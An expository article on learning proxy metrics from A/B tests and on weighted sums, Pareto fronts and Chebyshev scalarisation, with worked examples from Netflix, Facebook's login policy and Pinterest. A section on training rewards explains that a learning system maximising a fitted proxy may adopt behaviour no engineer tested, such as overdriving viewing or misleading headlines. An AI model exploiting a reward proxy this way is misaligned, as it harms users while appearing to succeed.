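Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show why running more tests of the same size doesn't help. On average, the covariance of the estimated effects equals the covariance of the true effects plus a noise term that shrinks only as the number of users in each test grows. A company with thousands of small tests would therefore get a very precise estimate of this sum, not of the true covariance. Using Netflix data, they plotted effects on a long-term metric against effects on a short-term one for 96 comparisons. The slope was about 50% steeper when they used one million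 users from each test than when they used 15 million.

With clickbait, for example, the error could reverse a sign. People who click a lot may also be more likely to subscribe, so noise pushes the two metrics in the same direction. But a change that makes headlines more misleading can raise clicks and reduce subscriptions. In small tests, the noise could hide this negative relationship completely.

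A company can correct for the noise by estimating it and subtracting it. The estimate is good because the noise depends on how metrics vary between users, and there are millions of users. Subtracting the noise reduced the median error in Netflix's estimated covariance by about 63%.

Tripuraneni and colleagues use a two-layer statistical model for the same purpose. The first layer describes how true effects vary across experiments, and the second describes how each estimate varies around its true effect. The overall spread of the estimates is the spread of the true effects plus the spread of the noise, so the model can recover the spread of the true effects once the noise is known. In a simulated example, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The raw estimates would then have a correlation of about 0.53,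 which would make a poor proxy look fairly good. Real experiments carry this risk too. In Google's tests, the noise in many metrics had a correlation of around 0.6 with the noise in the north star.

The noise also shrinks predictably as tests get larger, so a team can calculate the weights from the planned number of users before the test begins. This prevents anyone from choosing the weights after seeing which ones give the result they want.

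Tripuraneni and colleagues evaluated their method on 307 tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics that experts had picked. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests, measured performance on the remaining quarter, and rotated the quarters. They compared the result with fixed weights chosen to maximise the proxy score:

| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
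|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that depend on test size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Fixed weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Combining metrics helped more than letting the weights depend on the size of the test. Metric 2 moved significantly in more than a third of tests but had a proxy score of only 0.222, so sensitivity alone does not make a metric a good proxy. Metric 3 was almost redundant given the other two, although it had seemed reasonable to the experts.

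The best quality, 0.302, is still low. Under the formula for signs, a proxy of that quality would get the direction of the long-term effect right about 60% of the time. That figure includes many changes whose effects are too small to matter, but it is a useful check on the 100% precision, which was measured only on experiments with clear results.

### Learning from tests with a known winner

Another option is to collect tests in which the company already knows which version was better, and choose weights that identify the winner as confidently as possible. In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) did this for ShareChat and Moj, two short-video platforms with over 160 million monthly users each. They had 153 tests from 2023, of which 58 had a conclusive winner that staff had confirmed by methods such as repeating the test or deliberately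 making the product worse. The platforms recorded about 100 metrics, but Jeunen and Ustimenko used only ten to avoid overfitting.

For any set of weights, the strength of the evidence in a test is the z-score

z = (weighted sum in A − weighted sum in B) / standard error of the difference

where A is the known winner. Earlier work at the search company Yandex had chosen weights to maximise the average z-score. Jeunen and Ustimenko found that this can produce an untrustworthy metric, because one spectacular success can make up for a confident mistake.

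Suppose one metric scores 1.90 and 3.50 in two tests, and another scores −2.58 and 8.00. The averages are 2.70 and 2.71, so the second metric ranks higher, even though it gives strong evidence for the wrong version in the first test. Its 8.00 in the second test has no practical advantage over 3.50, which was already convincing.

Jeunen and Ustimenko therefore minimise the p-value, the probability of getting evidence at least this strong for A if there were no difference. A small p-value can't get much smaller, so there is little to gain from being more certain about an easy test. The average p-value is about 0.01 for the first metric and 0.50 for the second, which reverses the ranking. A variant of the method penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

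On experiments left out of training, the learned metrics trained on average z-scores sometimes contradicted the north star with statistical significance, while those trained on p-values did not. Statistical power, the share of real changes that a test detects, was up to 78% higher than with the north star. If the north star detected 20 real changes in 100, a 78% increase would mean detecting about 36.

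However, on their own, the learned metrics did not significantly outperform the best single metric. They were mainly useful for detecting changes that the other metrics missed. Testing the north star, the best single metric and a learned metric together raised statistical power by up to 210% over the north star alone, with a stricter threshold to account for the extra comparisons. Most of that increase came from adding the single metric, and the learned metric contributed another 25–30%. The combination could also reach the same level of confidence as the north star with as little as one eighth of the users.

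### Blending the proxy with the north star

A company may measure the north star during a test and still find it too noisy to rely on. A subscription service, for example, knows at the end of a test which members have cancelled, but the difference between the groups is usually too small to detect. The team then has to decide what to do if the proxy is clearly up and the north star is slightly down.

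Chou recommends judging the test by a weighted average of the two:

blend = a · (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) · (effect on north star)

He assumes that the company launches a change whenever the blend is significantly positive, and chooses a to maximise the expected gain in the north star from those launches. For a reasonably large test, the best weights are close to

w ∝ [S + (1 + z²)·E]⁻¹ c

As before, S describes how true effects vary across experiments, E describes the noise, and c holds the covariances with the north star, which is now one of the metrics in the sum. The threshold for significance is z. Without noise, the formula would put all the weight on the north star. As noise increases, more weight goes to the proxy.

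Maximising proxy quality gives the same formula, apart from the restriction to positive weights, but with E in place of (1 + z²)·E. At a one-sided 5% threshold, z is 1.645, so Chou's formula counts noise about 3.7 times as heavily. It does so because only significant results lead to a launch, and noisy metrics rarely produce significant results. A company that demands stronger evidence before launching should therefore put more weight on precise metrics, even if they agree less well with the north star.

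Chou applied this to a group of 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment versions. The team's north star was plays, a measure of viewing, and its proxy was clicks. Clicks moved significantly in about 60% of the versions and plays in about 25%. The best weights depended strongly on the number of users:

| Users per version | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
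| 5 million (the median) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size above the point where it reduces to clicks. Clicks alone also had a higher expected return than plays alone at every test size, even with 25 million users per version. These returns are predictions from a model fitted to the 15 tests, so they don't show that the rule raised plays in practice.

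Chou's simulations also show a danger in using only a proxy. When a change had no effect on the north star, a rule based on the proxy launched it more than 5% of the time, and this rate rose with larger tests. A larger test detects smaller effects on clicks, and in the model half of the changes that have no effect on plays raise clicks at least slightly. With enough users, the company would launch that entire half, because the extra data improves its estimate of the effect on clicks but not its knowledge of how clicks relate to plays.

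### What each method optimises

The methods share a formula, the weighted sum, but they define good weights differently:

| Method | What the weights maximise | How a larger test changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zito and colleagues | Correlation with the north star at each level of sensitivity | Not at all |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Correlation between the proxy's estimated effect and the true long-term effect | More weight on noisy metrics that agree with the north star |
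| Jeunen and Ustimenko | Confidence in the known winner | Not at all |
| Chou | Expected gain in the north star from launches | More weight on the north star |

Only Chou's method directly accounts for how much a launch is worth. The proxy score treats a change that raises retention by 1% and one that raises it by 0.01% as equally important if both are statistically significant. Counting mistakes may suit a company that mainly wants to avoid launching harmful changes, but a company that wants the greatest total improvement should care more about the size of the gains.

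*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* offers a way to compare any of these on the same scale. Each rule's score is the sum of the effects on the north star of the versions it would have launched in past tests. Using the same users to choose a version and measure its effect makes this score too high, because a version may win partly through a lucky draw of users that also inflates its measured effect on the north star. This bias is called the winner's curse. The solution is to split the users in each test, choose the winner from one part and measure its effect in the other.

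Netflix used this method on 123 past tests to compare its existing proxy with a new weighted sum. It estimated that the best rule using the new proxy would have increased total gains in the north star by about 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, but Netflix adopted the rule because switching was easy. One of the two new rules had looked far better than the other before the correction for luck, which showed them to be about equal.

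### Why weights for judging changes may not suit a training reward

All these methods assume that future changes will resemble past ones. Zito and colleagues treat the effects of past and future experiments as draws from the same distribution, which they consider reasonable for small adjustments to a recommendation algorithm. They refit their proxy every five or six months in case the distribution shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the same assumption, call it strong, and warn that their method may not work well where conditions change quickly. To compare rules, Netflix selected the 123 tests that most resembled the ones it planned to run.

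The assumption is plausible when the same teams keep making the same sorts of changes, but less so when a learning system maximises the weighted sum. The tests used to set the weights include only changes that engineers thought would improve the product. A learning system will adopt any behaviour that increases the sum, including behaviour that no engineer would have thought worth testing.

Bibaut and colleagues prove that if the north star depends nonlinearly on the metrics, the fitted weights approximate the average slope of that relationship at the product's current position. The approximation holds only if the effects are small, which they usually are in A/B tests.

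Suppose a video app's long-term value to someone who watches s videos a day is 10s − s². People currently watch two a day, where the slope is 6, so small experiments would give a weight of about 6 per video. That weight works for judging a change from 2.0 to 2.1 videos a day. But a system trained to maximise 6 points per video is still rewarded for increasing viewing beyond five a day, where the value peaks. If it gets people to watch ten, the reward rises by 48 points while the value falls from 16 to 0.

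Some changes also affect the north star directly, rather than through the metrics, as when autoplay annoys people. Bibaut and colleagues show that the weights can still be right for the part of the effect that passes through the metrics, provided these direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the metrics. That may be true of a varied set of past tests, but it is unlikely to stay true of a system that searches for whatever raises the metrics most, if misleading headlines and autoplay are among the most effective ways to raise them.

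Finally, some of the weight on a sensitive metric depends on the size of the tests. In the invented example, B got 78% of the weight in the smaller test only because A was so noisy. A training system that learns from billions of logged decisions has a different amount of noise, so the same split may not suit it.

The results of past experiments can still be useful for training. Jeunen and Ustimenko say they would like to use their learned metrics as reward signals. Zito and colleagues found several metrics that correlated with the north star but were too narrow for the final proxy. They added these to their machine-learning systems, and several of the resulting launches improved the long-term user experience.

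Correlation in past tests isn't enough to justify maximising a metric. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide, though it notes that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimised. For a fitted reward, that means training a policy on it and running an A/B test that measures the north star metric. A high score on the weighted sum that the policy was trained to maximise would show only that the training worked.

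## What a weighted sum can and cannot find

If all the weights are positive, no available policy dominates a policy with the highest weighted sum. A policy that dominated it would be at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher.

The proof assumes that higher is better on every metric, so costs need a minus sign. It can also fail if a weight is zero. *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) proves that a single winner is then still non-dominated, but tied winners may not be. For example, if a reward ignores message costs, two policies with the same engagement tie even if one costs twice as much, and training may return either.

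In many problems, some non-dominated policies do not have the highest sum under any set of weights. A system that Facebook built for failed logins shows why.

### Facebook's login decision

When someone mistypes a password, Facebook can offer to send a one-time code to their phone or email (action A) or ask them to try the password again (action B). A code usually gets the person in, but sending it costs money. Another attempt is free, but some people give up. If that attempt fails, Facebook has to choose again.

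Apostolopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to make this choice with the reward

r = w_u · UE − w_c · Cost

where UE is 1 if the user was active that day and 0 otherwise, and Cost is the money spent on codes. Both are known only at the end of the day, so the reward goes to the day's last failed login, and the learning algorithm passes credit back to earlier decisions. In a workshop version of the paper, Apostolopoulos and colleagues explain that Cost includes codes that users request themselves after giving up on their password. So even a policy that never offers a code costs something.

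To collect training data, Facebook chose A or B with equal probability after every failed login for three weeks. It then trained a neural network on these logs to predict the total reward that would follow each action, using inputs such as the time of day and the user's past login attempts. The policy picks the action with the higher predicted reward. Facebook didn't have to try half-trained policies on live users, because the network learned from logs.

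A one-month online test then compared this reinforcement learning (RL) policy with three others. Two of them always took the same action. The third was the existing system, which used supervised learning to predict the engagement and cost that would follow each action, then chose the action with the better weighted sum. It treated each failed login as a separate problem, without planning for later ones. These are the results relative to always taking action B:

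| Policy | Monthly engagement | Message cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 0 |
| RL | +2.55% | +70.3% |
| Supervised | +2.58% | +81.1% |
| Always A | +2.81% | +120% |

Each policy in the table has higher engagement than the one above it but also costs more, so on these estimates all four are non-dominated.

To choose between the three policies with a weighted sum, let e be the extra message cost, in percentage points, that the company would accept for one extra percentage point of monthly engagement. Each policy's score is e times its engagement minus its cost. Always B scores highest when e is below about 28, because RL's extra 2.55 points of engagement are then worth less than its extra 70.3 points of cost. Always A scores highest when e is above about 191, because its extra 0.26 points of engagement over RL are then worth more than its extra 49.7 points of cost. RL scores highest between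 those two values.

The supervised policy is never best, because it beats RL only when e is above 10.8/0.03 = 360 and beats always A only when e is below 38.9/0.23 ≈ 169. *Decision Methods and Models*, a set of lecture notes for a master's course, calls such options unsupported. A supported option in a finite set is often best across a range of weights, as RL is here.

No weighted sum selects the supervised policy, although its designers built it to maximise one. Their method maximised predictions for single decisions, and this may have been the best policy it could find. RL added an option that the older method couldn't produce.

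### Mixing policies at random

Facebook could improve on the supervised policy without training anything new. Suppose it randomly assigns 11.5% of users to always A and the rest to RL. The averages are then

engagement: 0.885 × 2.55 + 0.115 × 2.81 ≈ 2.58

cost: 0.885 × 70.3 + 0.115 × 120 ≈ 76

This matches the supervised policy's engagement at a cost about five points lower. The calculation assumes that the policy applied to one user doesn't affect other users' behaviour, which can only be roughly true on a social network.

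No positive weights select the supervised policy, because the mix scores higher than it under all of them. The mix's weighted sum is an average of the sums for RL and always A, so at least one of those two scores at least as high as the mix, and therefore higher than the supervised policy.

A set of outcomes is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The outcomes of the four policies alone don't form a convex set, but adding the outcomes of every random mix of the policies makes it convex. Miettinen proves that in a convex problem, every non-dominated solution is optimal under some set of non-negative weights. On a plot of engagement against cost, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding that line towards higher engagement and lower cost, as far as it can go while still touching the set. The line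 can't stop at a point in a hollow of the front. If the whole front curves inwards, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates, the line stops only at the two ends.

This also holds for policies that make a series of decisions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if there are finitely many situations and actions, the average outcomes of all randomised policies form a convex shape with flat sides. Every non-dominated randomised policy then maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. The result fails if policies must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation.

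Randomising between policies is only useful if the policies are good. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) advises mixing neighbouring policies on the outer edge of the set. If Facebook mixed "always A" with "always B" to get 2.58% more engagement, costs would rise by 110%, far more than with the supervised policy. In a second test, choosing A or B at random after each failed login gave 0.69% lower monthly engagement than RL and cost 3.78% more.

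Even if a company allows mixes, it can't use weights to pick a particular one. At e = 191, RL, always A and every mix of the two have the same score. RL scores highest if e is slightly lower, and always A does if it is slightly higher. Facebook would have to set the 11.5% itself. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) gives an extreme example with a straight front of many points. If each set of weights returns one solution, even infinitely many sets reach at most three points: the two ends and whichever point the algorithm returns when all of them tie.

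### Weights as exchange rates

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* that even when a weighted sum can reach the whole front, this doesn't determine where on the front a company should be. The company still has to choose the exchange rates between its metrics.

Only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which policy wins. In Facebook's training reward, w_u/w_c is how much the company would pay for one more day on which a user is active. In the comparison of the four policies, e is a ratio of percentages, and converting it to money requires the underlying totals.

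Suppose, using invented figures, that under always B Facebook has 10 million monthly users in the test and spends $100,000 a month on codes. One per cent of engagement is then 100,000 users and one per cent of cost is $1,000, so the thresholds of 28 and 191 correspond to about $0.28 and $1.91 per extra monthly user. If the price of messages doubles, the percentages in the table stay the same, but the dollar thresholds double to about $0.55 and $3.82. A company that values an extra user at $0.40 should then switch from RL to always B. If it had fixed e instead, it would have kept RL and unknowingly doubled what it was willing to pay for an extra user.

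Thinking in money also helps to avoid confusing the average cost of an extra user with the cost of the last few. Compared with always B, always A costs about $0.43 per extra user on average. RL gets most of those users for $0.28 each, and the remaining ones cost $1.91 each, which is too much for a company that values each user at $1.

Apostolopoulos and colleagues also compare policies by dividing total cost by total monthly engagement, and on this ratio RL was 5.93% better than the supervised policy. The ratio is a reasonable way to compare these two policies because their engagement is almost equal. But across all four policies, it would select "always B", since most people use Facebook anyway and spending less on codes always lowers the average cost per user.

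Teams often rescale their metrics before weighting them, for example so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100. Miettinen recommends this kind of scaling because the weights can otherwise be very misleading. But the trade-off implied by equal weights then depends on which options are being compared. For the four login policies, equal weights on the rescaled metrics imply e = 120/2.81, or about 43. If Facebook dropped the "always A" policy from the comparison, equal weights would imply an e of about 31, even though nobody had changed their view of what a user is worth.

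British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, tells analysts to weight each criterion by how much the difference between the best and worst options matters, not by the criterion's general importance. Safety matters a lot when buying a family car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get little weight. A weight set this way may be wrong for a training reward if the learner can find policies far outside the range of the original options.

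### Even steps in weights

A natural way to explore the front is to weight engagement by w and cost by 1 − w, and try w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With the percentages in the table, always B wins for the first ten values and always A for the last. RL never wins, because w would have to be between about 0.965 and 0.995. Even if Facebook used steps of 0.01, RL would win for only three of the 101 values, with always B winning for 97 and always A for one.

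Rescaling both metrics to a range of 0 to 100 helps a lot here. The original eleven values then select "always B" four times, RL five times and "always A" twice.

Smooth convex fronts have a milder version of this problem. Suppose that spending c thousand dollars on messages brings in √c thousand extra users, and that the company values each user at v dollars. To maximise v√c − c, it should spend v²/4 thousand dollars. Raising v in equal steps from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 increases spending from 1 thousand dollars to 4, 9 and 16 thousand, so each increase is larger than the last. Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that weights are tied to the slope of the front. Equal changes in weight therefore don't generally produce equal distances along it.

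Large jumps are a practical problem when every set of weights requires another training run. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) warns that a small change in preferences can greatly change the best solution, so a team may have to train many models to cover the front. In the login example, raising e from 27 to 28 switches the choice from always B to RL and increases message costs by 70%.

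### Daily engagement and the margin of error

The test also measured daily engagement. Compared with always B, it was 1.50% higher with RL, 1.49% higher with always A and 1.35% higher with the supervised policy. RL also had a lower cost than always A and the supervised policy, so it dominates both. Only always B and RL remain on the front, and RL is better if the company would accept more than about 47 points of cost for a point of daily engagement. Always A could be the right choice for a company that cares about monthly engagement, but it would not have the highest weighted sum of cost and daily engagement under any positive weights.

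Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The 95% intervals for monthly engagement all overlap (±0.183 points for RL, ±0.116 for the supervised policy and ±0.279 for always A). The cost intervals, which are between ±2.96 and ±4.16 points, don't overlap. RL therefore clearly has a lower cost than the supervised policy, but it may not have lower monthly engagement, and it may well dominate the supervised policy on both measures of engagement. RL also halved how often people turned off password-reset notifications, a metric that wasn't in the reward.

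The supervised policy's place in the gap is just as uncertain. If its true effect on monthly engagement were 2.61% instead of 2.58%, it would lie just outside the line between RL and always A, and it would have the highest weighted sum at exchange rates close to 191.

The lower threshold is more reliable than the upper one. It is 28, and moving RL's engagement and cost to the ends of their intervals keeps it between about 25 and 31. The upper threshold depends on the 0.26-point difference between RL and always A. If the true difference were 0.5 points, the threshold would be about 99, and if it were zero, no exchange rate would justify paying for always A. Noise of this size also makes the front harder to find.

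### When randomising is unacceptable

Random assignment is harmless enough for failed logins, and A/B tests also assign at random. But *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) points out that a mix delivers its averages only over many cases. If a notification system sends half its users two messages a day and the other half ten, the average of six is within a limit of seven, but half the users still get too many. A company that wants to protect every user has to apply the limit individually.

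Some outcomes are so bad that a good average can't make up for them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives an example from water management in which a randomised policy would be catastrophic for a nearby town. The average water level could be acceptable even though some of the individual levels cause floods. In other cases people may want consistency. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) constructs a mix that uses one policy 65% of the time and another 35% of the time. On average, this mix does better on both objectives than a particular deterministic policy, but the paper acknowledges that the deterministic policy's steadier results may be preferable.

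Randomising can also be fairer. If two people need something that only one can have, tossing a coin at least gives them equal chances. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for welfare measures that favour balanced outcomes. Some randomised policy always does at least as well as the best deterministic one, provided fairness is judged by people's expected outcomes.

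A company that can't randomise still doesn't need the options in the gaps if it would trade cost for engagement at a fixed rate, because one of the supported policies is always at least as good. Those options matter when its preferences have some other form, such as when it has to stay within a fixed budget. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* argues that finding the whole Pareto front is necessary only when policies must be deterministic, preferences don't reduce to fixed exchange rates, and the choice has to wait until the options are known.

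### Reaching the gaps

The simplest alternative is to maximise one metric subject to limits on the others. If Facebook maximises monthly engagement while letting message costs rise by no more than 100%, and doesn't allow mixes, it selects the supervised policy. This method can select any non-dominated option if the limits are set to that option's values on the other metrics. Any policy that met those limits and did better on the remaining metric would dominate the option, so no such policy exists.

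If a team enforces the limit by starting with a high value of e and reducing it until spending falls below the limit, it is still using a weighted sum, so it would jump from always A to RL and skip the supervised policy. A limit can also lead to poor trade-offs because it gives no weight to spending below the limit. Here, it adds 10.8 points of cost for the last 0.03 points of engagement.

Setting limits on one objective can also space options more evenly than a weighted sum does. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compared methods for designing a stiff, light beam, using 20 points for each method. Weighted sums gave irregular gaps between designs. Limits on one objective gave more regular gaps, although the designs still bunched together at one end of the front.

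Another option is Chebyshev scalarisation, which judges a policy by its worst shortfall. For each metric i, let zᵢ be the best value that any available policy achieves and fᵢ the value under the policy being judged. The method minimises the largest of

λᵢ · (zᵢ − fᵢ)

where λᵢ is the weight on metric i. In the login case, the best values are 2.81% more engagement and no extra cost. With a weight of 400 on engagement and 1 on cost, the shortfalls are

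| Policy | Engagement shortfall × 400 | Cost shortfall × 1 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1,124 | 0 | 1,124 |
| RL | 104 | 70.3 | 104 |
| Supervised | 92 | 81.1 | 92 |
| Always A | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The supervised policy has the smallest maximum, so the method selects it, as it would with any engagement weight between about 312 and 522. If Facebook allowed mixes of policies, a weight of 400 would instead select a mix with about 22% of users on always A. Unlike a weighted sum, Chebyshev scalarisation can pick out a particular mix, which is partly why Qiu and colleagues prefer it. They prove that it can reach every non-dominated policy, deterministic or randomised. But if several policies tie for the smallest maximum, some of them may be dominated.

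These weights are no longer exchange rates, because improving a metric improves the score only if that metric has the largest weighted shortfall. A weight of 400 doesn't mean that Facebook would accept 400 points of cost for a point of engagement.

Chebyshev scalarisation is also harder to train with than a weighted sum. A weighted sum of monthly totals equals the total of the weighted sums for each decision, so engineers can compute a separate reward for every decision. The largest shortfall depends on the monthly totals, so the right action now may depend on what has already happened. Qiu and colleagues handle this by repeatedly adjusting the weights on the objectives during training, but their algorithms produce randomised policies. They leave open how to find deterministic policies efficiently.

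In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), weighted sums missed solutions in the hollows of a Pareto front even with 11 sets of weights. The Chebyshev method found more varied solutions but lost some of them as learning continued. It also requires the best achievable value of each metric, which a learner usually doesn't have at the start. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) estimated those values during training and found that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev method performed most reliably on fronts with deep hollows.

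The extra effort is worthwhile only if the metrics conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev scalarisation to improve agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to tools and instructions. On one benchmark, the Pareto front contained only two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives.

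## Searching for the best trade-offs and choosing a policy

Companies usually have to find the Pareto front by testing different policies. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe tuning the ranking of Facebook's News Feed, where a single online test can require millions of people because the effects are small compared with the noise. Much of the skill in searching is therefore in learning enough from few tests.

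### A grid of weights

The simplest search trains one policy for each set of weights:

1. Choose a range of exchange rates between the metrics.
2. Train a policy at each rate, using the same logged data.
3. Estimate every policy's metrics on data that played no part in training.
4. Delete the dominated policies.
5. Train more policies wherever there is a large gap between neighbours.

With two metrics, the fifth step requires no guesswork. In the invented notification example near the start, policies A (3.0 visits from two notifications) and D (3.8 from ten) have the same weighted sum if each notification subtracts 0.1 visits. Training with that weight would find policy B (3.6 from five), which scores higher. If training had found nothing better than A and D, no weighted sum would select a policy between them, and the team could stop looking there.

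The number of policies in a grid search grows quickly as metrics are added. Two metrics require one exchange rate, and each additional metric adds another. Testing five values for each rate requires training five policies for two metrics, 125 for four and 3,125 for six. Training results also vary by chance, so a careful team will train several policies at each point, as LinkedIn did.

### Estimating a policy's results from logs

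A company can discard many candidates before any user encounters them. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data logged under an old one. One standard method requires a log in which the old system chose its actions at random, with known probabilities. The estimate is

value = (1/n) · Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward that followed decision i, π₀(aᵢ) is the probability with which the old system chose that action, and π(aᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would choose it in the same situation.

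Suppose a system made 1,000 decisions and sent a notification in a random 20% of them. The 200 notifications led to 60 visits, and the 800 decisions not to send led to 160. To evaluate a policy that always sends, we count each logged notification 1/0.2 = 5 times and ignore the rest, which gives 60 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.30 visits per decision. For a policy that never sends, we count each decision not to send 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, which gives 160 × 1.25 / 1,000 = 0.20. The same formula works for a policy that sends to some users and not others, even if nobody has ever run it.

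The estimate for "always send" uses only 200 of the 1,000 records. If the old system had sent notifications 1% of the time, the estimate would use about ten records, and if it had never sent any, the log would contain no evidence about sending them. The problem is worse for policies that make a series of decisions. If the old system tossed a coin before each of ten decisions, only one user in 1,024 would have received the exact sequence a new policy would have chosen.

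Another approach is to simulate users with prediction models. Letham and Bakshy replayed News Feed sessions with different ranking weights and used Facebook's existing models to predict how many comments and other interactions would follow. They compared these predictions with online tests of the same policies, in batches of 20. The predictions generally correlated with the test results, but the simulator tended to exaggerate the effects, more so for policies whose results were further from the current system's. They think this is probably because people's time and attention are limited. A model may correctly predict that someone would comment on any one of ten posts, but they won't comment on all ten.

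Offline estimates are therefore better for rejecting poor candidates than for deciding which of the good ones to launch.

### Bayesian optimisation over A/B tests

Looper tunes its settings by Bayesian optimisation, which is also the default method in Ax, an open-source platform that thousands of developers at Meta use for tasks such as tuning recommender systems. The steps are:

1. Test a first batch of settings, such as different sets of ranking weights, on live users.
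2. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the metrics for untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Calculate how much each untested setting can be expected to improve on the results so far.
4. Test the most promising ones.
5. Repeat until the improvement or the budget runs out.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar results. Its predictions are most certain near settings the company has already tested. Letham and Bakshy fitted a Gaussian process to 64 tests that varied nine parameters of News Feed's ranking formula. When they left out each test in turn, the model accurately predicted its result from the others. Olson, Santorella and colleagues (2025) write in *Ax* that searching with such a model requires substantially fewer trials than a grid or random search.

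With one metric, step 3 uses the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. With several metrics there is no single best result, so the search needs a measure of how good a whole front is. This is usually hypervolume, the size of the region that the front dominates, measured from a reference point that marks the worst acceptable result.

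Take policies A, B and D again, with a reference point of 12 notifications and 2.8 visits:

| Policy | Notifications below 12 | Visits above 2.8 | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 |
| B | 7 | 0.8 | 7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.2 |
| D | 2 | 1.0 | 2 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.4 |

Each policy dominates a rectangle, and the table counts overlapping parts only once, giving a hypervolume of 6.6. Policy C, with six notifications and 3.4 visits, would add nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. A new policy with four notifications and 3.5 visits would raise the total to 7.1, an improvement of 0.5.

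Suppose that, under the surrogate model, one untested setting has a 50% chance of achieving that result and otherwise adds nothing. Its expected hypervolume improvement is 0.25. Another setting has only a 15% chance of reaching 4.0 visits from five notifications, but that would improve the hypervolume by 2.4. Its expected improvement is therefore 0.36, so the search tests it first.

The reference point affects how much weight the search gives each policy. If we move it from 12 notifications to 20, D's contribution rises from 0.4 to 2.0, and the search becomes more likely to explore policies that send many messages. A team that would never send more than eight notifications a week should set the reference point at eight.

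Letham and Bakshy also gave the surrogate their simulator's results. A simulator can evaluate many more settings than a company can test online, and the surrogate learns from the online tests how simulated results relate to online ones. They found that adding the simulated results improved both the final settings and users' experience during the search. The simulator's bias depended on which parameters they were tuning, so the surrogate had to learn it again for each search.

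### One model with an adjustable trade-off

Pinterest found a way to change the trade-off without training another policy. Its system chooses two of the weights in the feed's ranking formula separately for each request. One is the weight on saving a post, and the other is the weight on seeing posts in the context of a related post. Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Choose seven values for each weight, which gives 49 combinations.
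2. On 1.25% of requests, use a random combination and record what the user does.
3. Train one neural network on 14 days of these records to predict, for each request and combination, the probability of at least one save and of at least one related-post view.
4. For each new request, use the combination with the highest value of α · P(view) + (1 − α) · P(save).

Here α sets the balance between the two goals, and a higher α favours related-post views. Pinterest can change α at any time because the network predicts each goal separately. The network runs alongside the ranking models, so it doesn't slow the feed down.

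To trace the front, Zhou and colleagues evaluated 25 values of α on a separate week of random records. They counted only the records in which the random combination matched the one the policy would have chosen, about one in 49 of the random records, or roughly one in 3,900 of all requests. Pinterest has plenty of records left after this filtering, but a small company would have few.

They then tested three values for two weeks, each on 1% of the feed's traffic. These are the changes relative to Pinterest's existing fixed weights:

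| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, online | Related views, predicted | Related views, online | Successful sessions, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

A session is successful if the user takes at least one key positive action. The policy with the smallest gain in saves did best on this broader metric, so a team that looked only at saves would have picked the wrong policy.

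Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between the predicted and online changes and conclude that the offline front is reliable enough to guide the choice. The predictions did rank the policies correctly, but each correlation comes from only three policies, and a high correlation doesn't mean the predictions are accurate. At α = 0.24, the predicted gain in related views was about four times the real one.

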